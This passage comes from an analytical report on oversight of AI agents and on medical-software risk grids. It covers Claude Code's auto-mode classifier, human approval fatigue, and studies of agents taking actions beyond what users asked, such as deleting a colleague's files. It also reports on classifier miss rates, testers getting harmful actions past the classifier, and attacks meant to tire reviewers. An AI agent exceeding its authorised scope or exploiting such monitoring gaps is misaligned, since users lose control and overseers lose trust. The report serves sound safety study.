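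The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or most of what its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Claude Code sometimes gives the classifier additional evidence. For example, before a command that might discard unsaved work, it checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, so the instruction has some enforcement outside the agent, unlike the freeze in the Replit incident. The instruction can still disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

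These criteria cover consequence and reversibility but largely leave out how likely an error is to be noticed. If the agent edits a billing program inside the project folder and introduces an error that miscalculates refunds, the edit never reaches the classifier, however hard the error is to notice.

### The August 2026 trial

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare the classifier with human review. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved the prompt.

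The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5% of the time. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length. At a catch rate of 5%, human approval would no longer be worthwhile for any of the three office-agent actions in the earlier expected-loss table.

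Human review would also have added little as a second check. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of these. Requiring approval from both would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. This suggests that people and the classifier may miss some of the same kinds of commands, though six cases are too few to be sure.

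The 13.6% figure may not hold in other settings. Anthropic studied its own product and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer working on a live customer database would probably pay more attention. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that had seen 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse the result for obvious dangers.

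The trial also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless actions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured this rate for the first version of the classifier in an earlier test, using 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions. It blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them.

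The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick filter alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

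Even if a classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, a classifier with these error rates would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Auto mode can tolerate this because the agent usually has to retry only once after a mistaken block. If every block went to a person instead, that person would soon learn that most alarms were false.

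Outside testers have also gotten harmful actions past the classifier. Anthropic reports that changes made in response cut the miss rate on the testers' cases from 12% to 7%.

The company's advice has also shifted. In the spring it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August it reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The two statements are compatible because the August comparison is with typical users, not careful ones. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

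### How users handle prompts

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they do engage with some requests. However, people often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, a reason that doesn't apply to routine commands. Reviewing plans also can't fully replace checking actions, because the agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

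Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found evidence of approval fatigue in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers consider an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and ship the result if it passed a test.

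The practitioners give riskier requests more scrutiny. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. In effect, they use an informal tier scheme, which weakens under time pressure.

Repeated success has a similar effect. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who reported checking less once the system seemed to be doing well. Some noticed only when an obvious failure caught their attention. When errors go unnoticed, people therefore tend to check even less.

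Many users also formally lower the tier. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any command and 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which permit almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users are not necessarily trying to evade oversight. A developer tired of approving small Python scripts may not realise that a rule allowing any Python program would also cover a script that deletes a database.

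Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), offers a more favourable interpretation. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to be replacing prior approval with live supervision. This is reasonable when a mistake develops slowly, but interrupting the agent can't undo a completed deletion.

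*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example because it displayed a command without its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because they leave out users whose agents behaved well.

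Auto mode reverses some of this loosening. When it starts, Claude Code suspends the broadest allow-rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular test. Users can still weaken the classifier. According to Anthropic, a user who writes a new list of rules without including the defaults discards the built-in rules, even the one against leaking data. A developer's exception can also override a soft block set by their organisation. An employer that wants a limit nobody can relax has to set it in centrally managed permissions, which apply before the classifier runs.

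Asking users to approve fewer actions may make them better reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that referring more actions to reviewers can be less safe than referring fewer, because reviewers tire. The trial's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a session has 200 prompts, with one dangerous action at a random point, and the user stops 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the chance of catching it is 8%. If a filter shows the user only ten prompts and includes the dangerous action 90% of the time, the chance is about 15%, almost twice as high but still far too low for an action that could destroy a business.

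Attackers may learn to exploit the same limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. It also describes Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

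### Harm in flagged sessions

A lower catch rate matters only if it leads to more harm, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting records in a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

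These figures come from real work, where people had something to lose, but they are harder to interpret than the trial's results. Flagged sessions are not a random sample. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions three times as often, for example, auto mode would have produced more serious harm per session overall, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who knew their work was dangerous may have preferred manual approval, which would make manual review look worse than it is. Manual mode also applies a user's own allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt.

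The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because auto-mode sessions can run longer and contain more actions, so each has more opportunities for something to go wrong. The comparison is consistent with the trial, but it can't show how much harm the classifier prevents. To measure that, Anthropic would need to assign modes at random and count harm across all sessions, including those that its safety systems didn't flag.

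### Which dangers people recognise

A browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock provides independent evidence about the kinds of danger people miss. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate in Anthropic's trial. But players knew they were looking for threats, and about a third of the commands were dangerous. A developer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command, and so has less reason to look for one.

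The differences between types of command are more informative than the overall rate, since every player faced the same artificial conditions:

| Type of command | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Erasing an entire disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contacting an unknown service | 33.4% |
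| Reaching beyond the task | Reading stored passwords or access keys | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting dangers whose damage would have been obvious anyway, and they most often missed those whose damage is hard to detect. The owner of an erased disk will notice within minutes, but the owner of a stolen access key may find out only when someone uses it. These misses are a problem for any scheme that relies on human approval to make up for low detectability.

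Practitioners' stated limits don't solve this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A reviewer can apply that limit only after recognising that a command would reach such data, and requests rarely make this plain. The most-missed command in the game ran a script with a routine name, and 64.7% of players approved it even though the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents.

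Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of requests to delete old build files, probably because the command for deleting a folder looks alarming. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players appear to have reacted partly to how dangerous a command looked, which helps only when a command's appearance matches its consequences.

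The classifier has an advantage here because its rules specifically cover the less visible dangers. When Anthropic tested the first version on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, many of them disguised, the classifier missed 5.7%.

### Actions that exceed the request

A command can be harmless in itself and still go beyond what the user wanted. Independent tests suggest that classifiers are much worse at recognising such commands than obviously dangerous ones. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files from a range of projects without saying whose files it could delete. The answer key permitted deleting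 only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the reviewer approved.

Under the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. All three also blocked some permitted actions, and there was no statistically reliable sign that they could tell the two kinds apart. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, and which parts of the system, the agent could change. They submitted the same actions again under both versions of the request:

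| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure of 67% differs from 13 in 24 because the reviewer's decisions vary between runs. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, the reviewer made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes, so a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

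For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the high miss rates don't mean that the reviewers were ignoring clear instructions. A human reviewer with the same information might have done no better, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one. The added sentences came from the answer key, so the improvement is a best case. Stronger models did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses to one in 24, but only because it refused to answer many of the requests and the software treats a refusal as a block.

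The agents also behaved differently when the request stated the limits. All three repeated the full set of tasks this way, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. One extra sentence therefore prevented mistakes that neither people nor classifiers catch well. This only works if the user knows the limits and remembers to state them, which is easier when specifying whose files the agent may delete than when listing every assumption behind a change to a ledger.

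Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested standing rules as a way to set an agent's limits in advance. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

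Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules left the decision for later. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. Yan added participants to the group with standing rules after the initial random assignment, so some of the difference between groups may be due to differences between the participants.

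A third group relied on an AI reviewer that approved safe actions and referred the rest to the participant. The reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them and approved the rest. A system that combines automatic review with human approval can therefore fail even when the automatic part works perfectly. Some of those approvals were probably sincere, since an action outside the task may still be welcome. Most participants were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, but far fewer let it announce their trip publicly. The study also involved no real money or messages.

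### Reserving review for irreversible actions

If people can read only a few requests carefully, it matters how many actions deserve their attention. Anthropic had its Claude model assess 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many.

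At that rate, the employee who would otherwise face about 380 approval prompts a day would get about three for irreversible actions, few enough to read carefully. The estimate is rough because almost half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that handles a company's mail would take irreversible actions far more often. Claude also assessed each call in isolation, so it would have missed harm that builds up over several steps, and it often could not tell a simulation from real work. A change to a ledger rule would count as reversible, so it would not trigger one of those three prompts, no matter how long an error in it stayed hidden.

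An AI supervisor might review the irreversible actions instead. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders, sent emails and adjusted stock. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model saw the work so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene once per run and did not know whether the run would fail. The researchers then restored the exact state before the intervention, let the agent continue five times, and compared its success rate with that of continuations from its original action.

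Five supervisors each watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. Each stepped in on at least 59 of the failing runs and on one to eight of the successful ones. They were better at recognising failing runs than at fixing them, as their interventions raised the success rate on those runs by 31 to 46 percentage points and many still failed. Better review of this kind is also slower and more expensive. The two best supervisors wrote roughly 6,000 to 9,000 tokens (fragments of text) at each check, compared with about 1,000 for the weakest, and an average run had 17 points at which a check could occur.

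The supervisors had a different job from Claude Code's classifier, which checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user permitted it. A refund of the wrong amount to the right customer could pass both checks. Catching the error requires looking at the order, the refund policy and any earlier payments, as a human supervisor would. The results may not carry over directly to a real business, because the researchers chose failures that the agents repeated reliably, and false alarms did almost no damage in the simulation.

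The weakest live supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at explaining failures afterwards. When told that a run had failed and asked for one correction, it raised the success rate by 45 points, compared with 31 points when it had to step in live on the same runs. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the agent reread a document instead of correcting the current action, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. An organisation choosing an AI supervisor should therefore test it on live decisions, including some where the agent's action is sound, because how well it explains past failures doesn't reliably predict how many it would prevent.

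## The international grid for medical software

Medical regulators had to sort software by risk long before companies had agents to oversee. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published a nine-cell grid for this purpose in *Software as a Medical Device*, usually known by its document number, N12. The grid assigns each product to one of four categories based on the patient's situation and how far the software's output determines what happens next. It has no separate axis for whether anyone would notice a wrong output.

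### Who wrote it and why

Bakul Patel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chaired the working group. According to the National Law Review (2014), its members included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, as well as industry associations and some companies.

Existing device rules dealt mainly with physical hazards, such as how deeply a device enters the body or how much energy it delivers. A program on a phone does neither, and harms patients mostly by giving someone wrong information. Gaffney (2014), in *IMDRF Proposes Framework for Regulating Device Software, Auditing Organizations*, quotes the forum's earlier view that those rules "do not readily translate" to standalone software. N12 therefore covers only software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, which excludes programs like the one that runs an infusion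 pump's motor.

The working group first planned to link each category to particular checks. A presentation of the March 2014 draft, IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014), included a table showing where regulators or other third parties should verify the maker's work. For example, it recommended independent verification of clinical effectiveness only for the highest-risk type. The draft then drew more than 700 comments. Patel's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2014) lists the resulting changes, which included replacing the section on controls and oversight with general "considerations" for makers. The group also reversed the numbering, so that IV became the highest category.

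The final version states that the framework "is not a regulatory classification" and that regulators would need to do more work before using it as one. N12 therefore gives a product a category but not an oversight tier. Guidance on clinical evidence from IMDRF (2017) partly restored the link between category and oversight. It considers independent review more important for categories III and IV, and accepts that makers of some low-risk software may declare their own evidence adequate. Even in the top categories, the reviewer can work for the maker, provided they have no conflict of interest and had no significant role in development.

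In a September 2026 report, eight of 14 authorities said they had fully implemented N12 (IMDRF, 2026). The other six, including the United States, said they had partly implemented it. The grid's legal role varies between jurisdictions.

### The nine cells

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care decisions | Output informs care decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (very high impact) | III (high) | II (medium) |
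| Serious | III (high) | II (medium) | I (low) |
| Non-serious | II (medium) | I (low) | I (low) |

The columns measure decision significance:

- **Treat or diagnose:** someone will use the output to take immediate or near-term action. The software may provide therapy through another device or a medicine, or it may diagnose, screen for or detect a disease.
- **Drive:** the output guides the next test or treatment. This includes aids to diagnosis or treatment, triage, and software that identifies early signs of disease.
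- **Inform:** the output will not trigger immediate or near-term action. The software may list treatment options or bring together information about a patient.

The rows describe the patient's situation:

| Situation | Why accuracy matters | Condition and treatment | Patients and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration, or to protect public health | Life-threatening; requires major treatment; sometimes too urgent for the user to reflect on the output | Fragile patients, such as children; specially trained users |
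| Serious | Accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm | Moderate progression, often curable; no major treatment; not normally urgent | Patients who are not fragile; trained or lay users |
| Non-serious | Accuracy is important but not critical for limiting irreversible harm | Slow and predictable; perhaps incurable but manageable; minor, usually non-invasive treatment | People who may not be patients; trained or lay users |

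IMDRF doesn't say how many of these features a product must have to belong in a row, so people could disagree about where to place a product whose features match different rows.

Each step down or to the right lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. A clinician's involvement therefore lowers the category by as much as a less dangerous illness does. Category III, for example, includes both software that diagnoses a serious condition and software that only aids diagnosis of a critical one.

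Patel describes the categories as groups with similar impact. For that to be true of these two products, clinicians would have to catch a large share of the diagnostic aid's errors. Suppose that both products err equally often, that nobody checks the software that diagnoses, and that an error does ten times as much harm in a critical situation as in a serious one. The products are then equally risky only if clinicians catch 90% of the aid's errors. If the harm is only twice as great, they need to catch 50%. N12 contains no measured catch rates. People overseeing coding agents have often fallen well short of these percentages, although a specialist reading a scan has more relevant training than many of them had.

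### What happened to detectability

The grid's rows describe how ill the patient is and how urgently they need treatment, which is related to the harm a wrong output could do but doesn't measure it directly. The columns describe how much influence the output has, which doesn't establish whether the person receiving it could recognise an error.

IMDRF did consider detectability. N12 lists 16 aspects of software and its use that can affect patient safety, including the user's ability to detect erroneous output, the user's dependence on that output and the transparency of the method. It reduces the list to the two axes because only some of the aspects can be identified from the product's intended use. The others are "still important" but do not affect the category. *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* also notes that transparency does not affect the category,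 and calls the approach "essentially consequentialist".

There is a practical reason to leave detectability out of the rating. A regulator can read the intended purpose statement, the maker's written account of what a product is for, before anyone has used the product, but finding out how often users notice its mistakes requires a test. The maker could run that test before release, though, so the reason is weak.

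The row definitions still refer to detectability. A serious situation is one where treatment is not normally urgent, "whereby providing the user an ability to detect erroneous recommendations". The forum says something similar in defining non-serious situations, where treatments are usually non-invasive. For critical situations, it warns that urgency may affect the user's ability to reflect on the output.

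More time helps a user who has some way of checking an output, but it doesn't provide evidence that the output is wrong, and a slow illness can hide an error for longer. If software underestimates the risk of a condition that takes ten years to develop, the patient may feel well for most of that time, and nobody will have reason to question the estimate. An error in an emergency may become obvious within minutes, though too late to help. Because the grid combines urgency with detectability, it can't show that errors involving a slow condition can be very hard to notice.

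Detectability also appears in a rule for lay users. When people without medical training use software in a serious situation without a professional's support, the forum treats the situation as critical. This moves a diagnostic tool from category III to IV, a tool that drives decisions from II to III, and one that informs them from I to II. The rule makes sense if lay users are less likely to recognise a bad recommendation. Elsewhere in N12, the forum warns that users who lack enough skill or become over-reliant on the software may not question inaccurate output, but only the lack of training can raise the category.

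### How the examples come out

One of N12's examples is software that analyses brain images of patients with acute stroke. Some strokes result from a blocked vessel and others from bleeding, and doctors need to know which before they give a clot-dissolving drug. The software belongs in category IV because its output determines treatment in an urgent, life-threatening situation.

Two tools for examining skin lesions differ by one category. The first analyses a lesion's shape and growth patterns and identifies it as malignant or benign. It is in category IV because it diagnoses a possibly life-threatening disease. The second takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses to diagnose the same disease. It is in category III because it only drives the decision. If a busy clinician simply accepted the second tool's suggestion, its errors could do as much harm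 as the first tool's, but it would still be in category III.

The second tool could arguably belong even lower. IMDRF puts it in category III partly because it aggregates relevant information. But IMDRF also defines informing that way, and informing in a critical situation is category II. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* argues that a proposed European rule, which relies on the same distinction between informing and driving, will lead to inconsistent decisions because the boundary is vague.

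Another example is software that calculates how much insulin a diabetic patient should take with a meal, based on carbohydrates, blood sugar and expected exercise. The forum places it in category II because it aids treatment of a condition that isn't normally urgent. Diabetes develops slowly, but too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours, and the choice of row doesn't account for that urgency. The lay-user rule would also raise the software to category III if patients use it without professional support, but the forum doesn't discuss this.

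The rule seems to be missing from other examples too. A phone app that listens for interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper with a tone is in category III, as a treatment in a serious situation. Most people would presumably use it at home, and use without professional support should put it in category IV.

The largest discrepancy concerns a monitoring system for elderly patients with several chronic conditions. It uses data from wearable sensors to identify a fast heart rate or signs of respiratory infection, and alerts caregivers. The forum places it in category I, reasoning that it only aggregates information and won't prompt immediate action. But under N12's own definitions, identifying early signs of disease counts as driving decisions, which would put the system in II, or in III if the patients are fragile enough for the situation to be critical. If the forum could arrive at I under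 definitions it wrote itself, a maker who wants a low category could probably defend one without saying anything false.

### Multiple uses and modules

When a maker's statement covers several medical situations, the product takes the highest category that applies. One example is software that combines laboratory tests to recommend diagnoses involving kidney function, heart risk and anaemia. Some of these conditions may be non-serious, which would put the software in category I, but others are serious, so the product is in category II.

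This rule stops a maker from basing the rating on the mildest use, but it also gives the maker a reason to write a narrower statement. A company could leave the serious conditions out of its description even if it expects doctors to use the software for them. N12 requires the statement to be accurate and complete, and a new assessment if a software change alters it, but the category still depends on what the maker writes.

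In software made of several parts, by contrast, each medical module keeps its own category, even inside a larger system or when connected to other devices. This is sensible for a hospital platform with both a blood-pressure record and a stroke analyser, since the record shouldn't need the same scrutiny as the analyser just because they are on the same platform.

The rule works less well when one module feeds another. One of N12's category I examples is software that sends a ventilator patient's carbon dioxide readings to a central database for later consideration. Suppose another product reads that database and recommends changes to the ventilator. A mistake in the first module, such as attaching readings to the wrong patient, could lead to a harmful recommendation, but the module stays in category I as long as its own statement hasn't changed. The recommending product would be in a higher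 category, but its reviewers may assume that the readings are correct. A database with no medical purpose of its own isn't a medical device under N12, even if a medical product depends on it.

The same problem arises with agents when a series of low-tier steps produces a high-tier result. Under the forum's guidance, makers should consider how connections between systems might fail, but doing so doesn't change any module's category.

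### What the 2025 document adds

In January 2025 the forum published a supplement, N81, which covers software inside hardware devices as well as standalone products. EFPIA (2024), the European pharmaceutical industry association, had asked the forum in comments on a draft to make clear that the document was a companion to N12. The final version, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), confirms that it doesn't replace the grid, and doesn't set a new one. The forum doubts that rigid categories are always possible or useful, and instead lists features that makers and regulators should consider. Three of these features are directly relevant to oversight.

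The first is autonomy. Independent software affects care without user intervention. Conditionally independent software does so only for some results, for example by clearing normal scans and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. The output of supervised software takes effect without approval, but a person watches and can stop it. Non-autonomous software gives its output to a person, who decides what to do.

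Explainability ranges from a decision tree the user can follow to a system whose logic the user can't evaluate. The timing feature covers whether the output comes early in the care process, as in triage, or late, as in a recommended dose. It also covers whether the user has time to review the basis for an output and whether harm could appear long afterwards. Other questions are whether too many alerts might make users stop responding and whether the software is a single point of failure. Together these come much closer to detectability than N12's axes do, but N81 has no formula for turning the answers into a category.

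Because experts don't agree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, IMDRF suggests setting it to 1 and using other factors to estimate the chance of harm. In the earlier formula for expected loss, pH(1 − dr), this leaves H(1 − dr), the expected loss once an error has happened. A maker then can't lower its product's rating by claiming that the software rarely makes mistakes. This is useful for ranking products, but it overstates their expected losses, so it isn't enough to decide whether a particular review is worth its cost.

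The forum also recommends assigning the category before adding any risk controls. This seems to conflict with N12, where a clinician's role in the decision lowers the category. The two are compatible if the clinician is part of the intended use rather than a safeguard added later, but a maker has considerable freedom to choose either description.

N81's main worked example, a program that searches health records for people with prediabetes, shows how a human reviewer can miss an entire class of errors. The program estimates each patient's likelihood of developing diabetes and gives the clinician only those above a threshold. The clinician can check the record of a healthy person flagged by mistake and correct the error, but never sees the at-risk patients the program misses. The forum acknowledges this but considers the overall impact modest because the condition isn't urgent and routine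 care offers other chances to find it.

The forum doesn't assign this program a category. The example's title calls it a "primary diagnostic", while the discussion describes it as an aid. On N12's grid, the program could be anywhere from category I, if it drives decisions about a non-serious condition, to category III, if it diagnoses a serious one.

Another comparison in N81 challenges the grid's emphasis on the patient's illness. It involves pain-relief software used by two groups, cancer patients who also take pain medication and osteoarthritis patients who can't take other pain relief. The forum suggests that the risk could be higher for the second group, since they have no alternative if the software fails. A rater who looked only at the seriousness of the disease would probably conclude the opposite.

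### Applying the grid to single actions

N12 rates a product with a stated purpose, but an office agent might answer routine mail, delete files and change the ledger within an hour. If the agent counted as one product with many uses, the highest-category rule would give every action the category of the most dangerous one, and a routine reply would need as much oversight as a mass announcement. An oversight scheme for agents therefore has to rate each action, including its target and how many people it affects.

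The rows would need to describe the harm a wrong action could do instead of the situation in which it takes place. An agent's order for printer paper is minor even in intensive care, while an error by the insulin calculator can be more urgent than the illness.

The columns also become much less useful once an agent acts directly. Drafting a price announcement might count as informing or driving, because the owner still decides whether to send it. If the agent sends the announcement itself, the action belongs in the first column, as does nearly everything else the agent does through its tools. Only three of the nine cells remain in use. The mass email, the ledger change and the file deletion from the earlier example have the same consequence, so they would all receive the same category despite their very different expected losses.

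Replacing the columns with levels of detectability would separate the ledger change from the other two. Reversibility could then lower the row for the file deletion, because a backup exists and someone will probably notice that the file is gone, but not for the ledger change, because its errors usually go unnoticed. An organisation that still wanted human approval to reduce the required oversight could first set the category as if there were no approver, as N81's advice on risk controls suggests, and then reduce the oversight only if tests showed that reviewers catch that kind of error.

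The module rule would also have to change. If an action is known to supply data for a later decision, it should take at least the category of that decision. If the connection isn't known, the platform needs running totals or some other record of what the agent has already done.

Finally, a single action has no intended purpose statement. The nearest equivalent is the user's request, which often leaves out important limits, as Yang and colleagues found in their tests of coding agents. The platform would have to determine the category from the command, its target and its likely effects, and ask the user about any limits that those don't reveal.

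## The medical grid in European and American regulation

The nine-cell grid has no legal force, so its effect on oversight depends on the requirements regulators attach to it. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts software into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, mainly under Rule 11. The step from class I to IIa matters most to makers, because a notified body must check products in class IIa or above before they go on sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to certify devices. The United States assigns its classes differently, but in both systems much depends on what the maker says the product is for.

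### Rule 11 and its guidance

Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

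The rule is mostly about consequence. Decision significance, the grid's other axis, comes in through guidance from a committee of member-state representatives. An annex to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) matches each cell of the grid to a class:

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care decisions | Output informs care decisions |
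|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the nine cells are in class IIa and none is in class I. The guidance merges the grid's two lowest categories, so software that lists treatment options for a mild condition is in the same class as software that diagnoses one. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found clarifications but no substantive changes in the committee's June 2025 revision. The guidance is not legally binding, so a notified body can disagree with a maker who has followed it.

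Virtually no medical software is in class I, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*. This is because software counts as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Nearly any output that serves such a purpose could inform a diagnostic or treatment decision, which puts the product in class IIa.

One exception in the 2019 guidance is an app that predicts fertile days for people who want to conceive. An app that makes the same prediction for contraception is in class IIb under a separate rule. The difference is reasonable, since a wrong prediction delays a pregnancy in the first case and may cause an unwanted one in the second. But two products with identical code can be two classes apart because of their stated purpose.

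Software under the monitoring provision can't be classified higher than IIb, so a maker might describe a diagnostic product as a monitor to avoid class III. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the committee's guidance prevents this by reserving the provision for software that only monitors.

### What each class requires

| Class | Check before sale | Safety report after sale |
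|---|---|---|
| I | The maker's own declaration, with minor exceptions | Updated when necessary |
| IIa | A notified body audits the maker's quality system and a sample of its technical files | At least every two years |
| IIb | The same, with more extensive sampling | Every year |
| III | A notified body assesses the file for each product, and the maker usually needs a clinical investigation | Every year |

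The basic safety requirements apply to every class, and even the maker of a class I device needs clinical evidence for its medical claims. But nobody outside the company has to review that evidence before the device goes on sale.

No one outside the company has to check the classification. If a maker puts a class IIb product in class IIa, a notified body still examines the product and may notice the mistake. If the maker puts it in class I, no notified body is involved, so the mistake that removes the most oversight is also the hardest to detect. It may last until a national authority inspects the product or someone complains.

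For software that uses AI, the class also affects duties under the EU's AI Act. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk under that law if it needs a notified body, so moving to class I can remove both the notified body's review and the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of those requirements, but Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them.

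### The Commission's proposed rewrite

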